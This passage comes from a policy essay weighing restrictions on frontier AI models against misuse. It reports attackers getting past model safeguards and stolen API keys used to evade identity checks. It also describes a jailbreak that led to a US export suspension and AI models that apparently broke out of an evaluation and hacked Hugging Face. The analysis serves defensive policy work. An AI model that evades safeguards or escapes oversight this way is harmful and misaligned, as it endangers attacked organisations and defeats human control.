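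For a while, this control prevented about half of one kind of harm and almost none of another. It also had an advantage that AI controls lack, because methamphetamine gets used up and a shortage therefore affects people who already take it. A downloaded model can be used indefinitely, and neither a later chip shortage nor a better-guarded successor affects the copies people already have.

Malware services also return after police disrupt them. Bumblebee came back about five months after it was targeted in Operation Endgame, an international police campaign. Police hit another malware service, DanaBot, in May 2025, and researchers found a new version that November. Open-weight models take about five or six months to match closed ones, so each disruption lasted for a useful time. However, a service's return date is weak evidence of how long its customers were disrupted, because they may have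 switched to a competitor within days.

Illicit resellers of AI access can recover much faster than this, because they need new accounts more than new software. Anthropic banned one reseller platform in May 2026, and its operator had access again within days.

### A beginner with two closed models

*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, a June 2026 report by the security research group OALABS, describes a careless hacker who broke into a server belonging to a friend of the researchers and used it to attack others. Before cleaning the machine, the friend copied the hacker's working directory, which held more than 1,000 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, tools in which a model writes and runs programs.

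A low-skilled attacker got into at least 14 companies. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that he often gave only vague instructions, and that Claude researched exposed services, identified possible flaws and wrote the exploit code. He was also bad at hiding his identity. He asked Claude to edit a CV with his full name on it, and on another occasion confirmed his home internet address.

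Across all those sessions, Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex flagged one, or about one for every hundred sessions, although the work was mostly breaking into other people's computers. Help Net Security says he got past most of these warnings.

Critics of restriction can fairly say that the safeguards barely slowed him. As supporters of monitoring would expect, he preferred a convenient service that could record his crimes and his name, although nobody stopped him in time. If he had rented a server and run an open-weight model instead, neither developer would have had anything to find.

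The logs came from his side, so they show the warnings he saw but not whether Anthropic or OpenAI had flagged his accounts internally, or what their staff did about it. His attacks came before or around the release of the open-weight GLM-5.2, so a similar beginner might choose differently now.

Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* describes a lone hacker who compromised nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. His 1,088 prompts produced 5,317 commands, about five per prompt, and Claude Code ran about three quarters of the commands sent to government computers.

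Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on a much larger collection of logs that hackers had left exposed. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports the main result, that hackers of all skill levels relied mostly on closed models and easily got around the safeguards. This is useful evidence that many misusers keep using models that developers can monitor. It is weaker evidence of how many do, because the logs came from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. A hacker using a private model and homemade software would be less likely to appear in them.

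Some misusers certainly know they may be monitored. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) shows forum users recommending self-hosted open models to avoid monitoring and sharing lists of unrestricted services. People don't always follow forum advice, particularly when a monitored model is more convenient and usually does what they ask.

### What the developers caught

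In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that the people behind them were mostly using AI to speed up existing methods. A month later, Anthropic reported on the Chinese spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it called GTG-1002. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. It noticed the campaign in mid-September and banned accounts over the next ten days. By then the spies had broken into a few of their targets.

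Check Point Research notes that independent researchers disputed the disclosure because it contained no technical traces that other defenders could look for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and gives such traces for many of its cases. Its main claim about hacking is that the methods of GTG-1002 have spread to every kind of attacker Anthropic investigated.

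The new cases vary widely. One group of Russian spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations, and one of its automated searches turned up more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in network equipment in a month. A single French-speaking activist broke into a third of the 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations he targeted.

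Monitoring eventually found all of these people, but often after the damage was done. One of the criminals in the report went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A reviewer who reads the alert the next morning can prevent that attacker's next break-in, but only an automatic block would have helped the first victim of an attack this fast.

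Misusers also got around identity checks by using stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a customer's account. The French-speaking activist worked entirely on stolen keys for a month, and his requests looked to Anthropic like those of the keys' legitimate owners. Another group used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack further organisations. Strict vetting of new customers doesn't prevent this unless existing customers also guard their keys.

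Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or on any Mythos model, and credits the safeguards. The safeguards may be the reason, but Fable had been on public sale for only part of the summer, and Mythos had few users. Attackers may also not have needed a better model. None of the operations relied on a wholly new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and phishing, and Anthropic's older models were evidently good enough for those.

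Developers' reports on misuse can't show how much misuse goes undetected. Anthropic says that it chose its cases because they were notable and that they aren't typical. If it finds ten hacking groups, the total could be 11 or 200. More cases in a later report could mean more misuse or better detection.

### Where blocked users went

The September report is more informative about what people do after a block, because Anthropic sometimes saw them try again.

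| Who | What stood in the way | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of a reseller platform serving virologists | Blocked requests, then a ban in May 2026 | Regained access within days; sent requests that Claude would refuse to more permissive models |
| Researcher working on bird flu | Biology safeguards on the stronger Claude models | Kept working for weeks with two weaker ones |
| Russian-speaking criminals seeking an unreleased Claude model | No access | Tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed |
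| Alibaba, allegedly copying Claude's reasoning | A ban on one pool of fraudulent accounts | Moved its traffic to a second pool |
| Z.ai, allegedly copying hacking skills | Fable's cyber safeguards | Switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model |

All five persisted, as expected, since these were people Anthropic's investigators could follow from one attempt to the next. An opportunist who lost interest after a refusal would never appear in a threat report. The table therefore describes determined actors and does not show how many others gave up.

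Misusers who persisted didn't always get what the restrictions had denied them. The criminals never obtained the unreleased model, which is direct evidence that withholding a model can work. Anthropic estimates that the bird flu researcher got mostly clerical help from the weaker models, much less than a stronger one would have given. In the Central African Republic, a Russian propagandist wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude's refusal may have protected someone, but the propagandist used anonymous sources instead and kept broadcasting.

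Z.ai also switched models, with larger consequences. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's researchers turned public lists of vulnerabilities into hacking exercises before GLM-5.3's release. They gave up on Fable because its safeguards spoiled the results, so they collected solutions from another American developer's top model and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use, but GLM-5.3 still came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

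Anthropic is accusing a competitor, and it is not known how much the copied answers improved GLM-5.3. If the account is accurate, Anthropic protected its own models' answers well, but Z.ai found good enough ones elsewhere, which is the same problem as in the Webstresser case. A block by one developer is most useful when the model a misuser would turn to next is either equally well guarded or much worse.

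### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, a misuser who gets every answer from a model still has to do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested how much a model helps with that. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, then asked them to do laboratory tasks that together imitate the steps of making a virus from its genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results. Earlier hands-on trials were rare, and most were short or had ten participants or fewer.

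The main outcome was completing the core of this work. About four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) managed it, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). These numbers are too small to rule out a sizeable effect. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, and a six-point gain would nearly double the success rate. The AI group did better on most of the individual tasks, however. For example, 69 per cent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

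More than nine in ten people in each group failed, so the main obstacles were ones the model didn't remove: technique, practice, and noticing when something has gone wrong. Withholding a mid-2025 model from novices like these would have prevented little. Measures that make the materials harder to get would still have applied to the few who succeeded.

That conclusion could already be out of date, because the models tested were a year older than Fable 5 and nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer say this of its current models.

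The trial also provides no evidence about trained scientists, who don't face a novice's main obstacle. All five of Anthropic's biology cases involved working researchers, several of them in state programmes. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. Its classifiers are mainly meant to stop novices from making known biological weapons, and in two of the five cases they deliberately allowed work on toxins, because the same research can lead to painkillers. The safeguards are therefore strictest on the people least able to use the answers. Anthropic concludes that frontier biology needs vetted access, so that a developer can assess the laboratory as well as the question.

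### How much harm is left

In the earlier mathematical model, s is the share of harm that continues under restriction. It depends on different factors for a withheld AI model and a guarded one. If a developer withholds an AI model completely, s = rq, where r is the share of would-be misusers who carry on using something else, and q is the harm they then cause as a fraction of what they would have caused with the withheld model. If 80 per cent carry on and do half as much harm, s is 0.4.

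A guarded public model also lets some misuse through. If safeguards and monitoring stop a share d of misusers in time, and all misusers are equally harmful, then s = 1 − d(1 − rq). With the same r and q, stopping 90 per cent of misusers gives s = 0.46, and stopping 25 per cent gives s = 0.85.

In Anthropic's Firefox test, Opus 4.6 produced about 1 per cent as many working exploits as Mythos Preview. If harm were proportional to such exploits, q would have been about 0.01 in April for a misuser who had to fall back on Opus 4.6. By the end of August the fallback was GLM-5.3, which nearly equalled Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, so q had risen to about 0.9. The two estimates come from different tests, but the rise is far too large for that to matter much.

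For ordinary break-ins, q was probably close to 1 all along. The beginner with 14 victims, the Mexican case and the groups in Anthropic's report all managed with models that anyone could buy. Withholding Mythos Preview would have affected them only if the model had let them do something worse. So restriction probably left most everyday hacking in place, but for about five months it may have prevented nearly all the misuse that required top-level exploit writing.

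Nobody has a good estimate of r for AI. The booter studies suggest that total misuse might fall by a third for a few months after a broad disruption, and by less if only one service closes. But these studies count attacks, and harm could fall by much less than a third if the customers who left were the least dangerous.

To judge a restriction, developers need to measure the harm that blocked misusers go on to cause across all services. One developer can't do this alone, because its records don't distinguish misusers who left for a competitor from those who gave up. Developers would have to share the identities of people they had banned, and people who investigate attacks would have to record which model the attacker used. A developer about to tighten its safeguards could also apply them first to a random half of its accounts, while still banning anyone it caught in either half. If misusers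 in the stricter half went on to harm nearly as many victims as those in the other half, counting attacks made with other tools, then misusers had cancelled most of the benefit by switching tools.

The share d is easier to estimate, using a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose Anthropic detects 200 attackers in a year without outside help. Investigators separately recover logs, as OALABS did, from 40 attackers who used Claude, and ten of those are among Anthropic's 200. This suggests that Anthropic detects about a quarter of attackers, so the total is around 800. The estimate assumes the two lists are independent, but careless attackers are more likely to appear on both, so the true total would probably be higher. Anthropic would also need to know which of the 200 it had stopped before they did any damage.

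## What restriction costs legitimate users, and who decides

Most people who run into a restriction mean no harm. They wait months for a model, show a passport to use it or get a refusal during legitimate work. Some of them would have used the model to repair software that attackers will later target. Developers largely decided who got access until June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer.

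### How many users to admit

Each user a developer admits adds the benefit of that user's repairs and the risk that the user, or someone who steals the account, does damage. If the developer starts with the organisations whose repairs protect the most people, each later user adds less benefit. The risk per user doesn't fall in the same way and may rise, since a small firm is likely to guard its account less well than Microsoft does.

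Suppose the first user's repairs prevent $10 million of harm, the second user's $5 million, and the nth user's $10 million/n. Each user also adds an expected harm, c, from leaks and misuse. The developer should keep admitting users until $10 million/n falls to c. That happens at 500 users if c is $20,000, and at 5,000 users if c is $2,000.

| Users admitted | Net benefit if each user adds $20,000 of expected harm | Net benefit if each adds $2,000 |
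|---|---|---|
| 50 | $44.0 million | $44.9 million |
| 200 | $54.8 million | $58.4 million |
| 500 | $57.9 million | $66.9 million |
| 2,000 | $41.8 million | $77.8 million |
| 5,000 | −$9.1 million | $80.9 million |

Stopping at 200 users achieves 95 per cent of the greatest possible benefit with the higher risk but only 72 per cent with the lower risk, so a short list gives up less of the benefit when each user poses more risk. Vetting and monitoring lower the risk per user, so a developer that does them well has reason to admit more people. The amounts are invented, and the example assumes that the developer can rank users correctly, which is hard. The only maintainer of an obscure program may matter more than a large bank if thousands of products contain that program.

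Glasswing grew from about 50 partners to about 200 in June, but Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and people to need the most advanced cyber tools. If that means 200,000, Glasswing had reached one in a thousand of them. In the example, admitting 200,000 users makes sense only if each adds no more than $50 of expected harm. An ID check seems unlikely to make a hacking model without safeguards that safe, so access on this scale probably requires a narrower product. Claude Security, which only scans code and suggests patches, is an attempt at one.

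Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that US officials thought some Mythos partners were too closely linked to China. The concern was reportedly about a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic wanted its June expansion to protect communications, among other industries, so the same company could be valuable as a defender and also a possible source of leaks.

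A week after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI objected to hand-picked lists in general. It wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it preferred objective criteria such as proof of identity. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from limiting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

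Published criteria give rejected applicants grounds to contest the decision. But OpenAI still chose the criteria, and it offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to users it had vetted. In May it released the successor, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, in limited preview too (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). So in practice, OpenAI differed from Anthropic mainly in how many people it was willing to vet.

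### The Hugging Face investigation

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for download. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI system broke into the company's network in July. A malicious dataset ran code on one of the machines that process uploads. The attacker then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first sent the logs to leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code. The team then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company. The work took hours, when it would usually take days. Hugging Face did not name the commercial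 models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, as saying there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. Delangue has an interest in the matter because his business depends on open models. In its own account, the company was more careful and wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

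The company's reading is better. The case shows that safeguards can obstruct honest work when it is urgent, but an attacker could paste in the same exploit code and ask for a version that works. However, explaining what an intruder did is much less dangerous than improving the intruder's tools, and a classifier that assessed the requested task as well as the pasted text might have allowed the investigation.

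Hugging Face also had the hardware and staff to run a large model itself. Saxe estimated that GLM-5.2 needs eight H200 chips, which a hospital is unlikely to have spare during a break-in. The hospital could rent a server, but it would then be sending its stolen credentials to another company.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before they need it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns them not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material. Getting approved in advance should help, since Anthropic's Defense tier covers incident response. But that tier's safeguards still interrupted most attempts in Anthropic's test of cyber operations, so it makes sense for a security team to try the tier on old logs before relying on it.

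Anthropic deliberately causes some false refusals. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless as well as those that look dangerous, so that someone who gets slightly past a classifier gets answers only to harmless requests within this safety margin. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users. Better classifiers can reduce false refusals, but some will remain for as long as Anthropic wants a margin.

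### The June suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, teiss reports, citing Reuters.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* draws on Bloomberg's report of the letter. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone.

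The public learned the official grounds when Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick relied on two powers. One covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and the other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He did not specify which military-intelligence uses he meant.

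The immediate cause seems to have been a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

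This is Anthropic's account of its own product, and the government's account differs. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the decision rested on an official evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. Anthropic, however, says CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if officials were worried about what the model could do on the rare occasions when its safeguards failed, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the evaluation.

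A ban on foreign nationals makes some sense as a response to foreign spies, although they are unlikely to register under their real nationality. It is a weaker response to a jailbreak, because American criminals can use the jailbreak just as well.

Lawyers also doubted that Commerce had the power to issue the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud was not an export. *Harvard Law Review* considers the possible answer that a foreign user can extract the technology by distilling the model's replies. But the rules on releasing technology to foreigners in the United States exempt compiled programs, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the original code from them. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees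 in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions, by Semafor's count, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He didn't mention Fable 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Glasswing's international partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government.

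Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that, under the agreement, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, disclose malicious use and work with officials on future releases, and Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one did, so users still had a worse product after the models came back.

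Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration in both industries, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says the loss of access stunted allies' cyber capabilities. That seems too strong for models that had been out for three days. Fable 5 already passed cyber requests to Opus 4.8, which remained available, so security teams lost little beyond the use of Fable 5 for ordinary coding. Anthropic's other models were unaffected, so partners who lost Mythos 5 could presumably return to Mythos Preview. The lasting damage was probably to confidence, because every company that relies on a frontier model now knows it could lose access in an evening.

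### Costs of restriction and costs of the June order

Many of the complaints in June concerned things that a better order would have avoided. If Commerce had found a serious jailbreak and handled it well, it would have shown Anthropic the evidence, given the company a week to repair the safeguards and suspended only Fable 5 if the repair failed. Customers would still have lost a useful model for a while, as they would under any restriction.

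| Cost | Where it comes from | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Capable defenders who don't get the model | Restriction as such | Wider vetting; narrower tools for everyone else |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Restriction as such; a wide safety margin adds to them | Better classifiers |
| Blocked work during an emergency | Partly restriction, partly poor preparation | Approval and a trial run beforehand |
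| Americans losing access under a rule about foreigners | The June order | Time to build a nationality check, or a rule that doesn't need one |
| Anthropic's foreign engineers losing access | The June order | An exemption, which Lutnick granted after two weeks |
| No published evidence or date of return | The June order | Written reasons and a time limit |

### Objections about power

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that tighter access concentrates control over AI in a few companies and government agencies. One of its examples is from the launch of Fable 5, when Anthropic switched users to an older model without telling them if its classifiers flagged them for suspected distillation. Anthropic did tell users when it made the same switch for cybersecurity or biology. Researchers objected, and the Stimson Center reports that Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible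 on 11 June. Public criticism brought about this change within two days, but only because researchers knew about the policy.

Officials may also use access rules to punish a company they dislike. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a vague standard that did little to dispel the suspicion of retaliation. But Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, notes that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which suggests that the security concern was at least partly genuine.

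Keeping a model from the public also leaves its developer free to use it internally, which can still cause harm. OpenAI's own models carried out the Hugging Face attack after breaking out of an evaluation. Neither customer vetting nor public release would have prevented that, so the remedy is outside scrutiny of what developers do with models before anyone else has them.

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, was more bothered by the shortage of rules than by the restriction itself. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, he accepts that the models' capabilities are real and that an export control can gain some time. He objects that the government could shut off a widely used system with one letter, having published no threshold and offered no way to contest the decision. Only ten days earlier, the White House had chosen a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models. More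 than 80 security specialists, led by Alex Stamos, called the shutdown reckless.

Four members of Congress raised similar concerns with Lutnick in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published on 18 June. They asked whether other available models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, and who could restore access. Export licences normally go to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review, but Kessler later gave a partial answer, saying that orders like this one don't need their approval. He added that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary scheme, which puts pressure on them to comply.

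Other countries have a further problem, since their citizens can't vote out the officials who make these decisions. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. It contrasts the voluntary American scheme, whose threshold for covered models is classified, with the EU's AI Act, which sets out in public law when officials may demand information and evaluate a model. RUSI expects countries that fear another cut-off to turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

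The policy writer Anton Leicht had predicted much of this before the suspension. In *Cut Off*, he argues that security is only one reason access will narrow. Serving a frontier model takes scarce chips, so a company can't add foreign customers almost for free, as it could with ordinary software. Falling prices don't solve this because they only make older models cheap. He also expects Washington, once it controls access, to use that control in unrelated disputes, such as trade negotiations.

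Leicht proposes that allied countries offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access to the companies' models. A company that broke the agreement would have a data centre it couldn't power, and a government that forced the breach would face angry American investors. This might discourage a long cut-off, but it would have done little on 12 June, when Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with an export order and a contract with a foreign customer would have been no defence.

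### What better rules could change

Supporters of restriction can accept many of these complaints and still defend the practice. A time limit would address some of them, and the Stimson Center concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. If orders like the June one expired after 14 days unless officials published their reasons, Commerce would have had to explain itself or let the order end on 26 June, only four days earlier than it did.

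Restriction can become permanent in practice even if each model is restricted only for a limited time. Leicht describes a future in which security agencies get each new model first, then trusted defenders, then vetted companies, and the public gets full use of it only after the agencies have received its successor. Most people would never have the best model. That is tolerable if the purpose is to repair software before attackers can use a model, but a start-up would be at a lasting disadvantage against a competitor with earlier access.

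Wider vetting shortens the wait for people who can prove who they are. It does less to reduce the concentration of power, because the same companies still vet users and can still withdraw approval. Letting users appeal to someone outside the company would help more, particularly for independent researchers, who have no large contract to bargain with.

Published criteria would have been useful in June. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a way to score jailbreaks on four points: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two, since weaker models could do the same and it unlocked only routine defensive work. It might score higher on the third, because it involved little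 more than asking the model to fix some code. An official using these criteria could still have judged the technique dangerous, but would have had to say why. Anthropic has invited comments on the draft, which is sensible because companies shouldn't have the final say on whether their own models are too dangerous to sell.

The government could publish criteria too. Mayer Brown points out that the export rules already have a holding category for new technologies, where the Commerce Department could list the technical features that concern it. Officials might object that a detailed list would reveal to adversaries which abilities worry American intelligence agencies. That concern could justify keeping some test results secret, but it isn't a reason for companies to learn the rule only after breaking it.

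Outside review is harder in an emergency, because a committee that takes a month is too slow to stop an attack already under way. The government could act first and submit its evidence within days to a court or to evaluators with security clearance, who could then lift the order. The evaluators would need to be free to disagree in public. According to Krikorian, the administration told its own AI testing unit to stop publishing while it carried out the June order.
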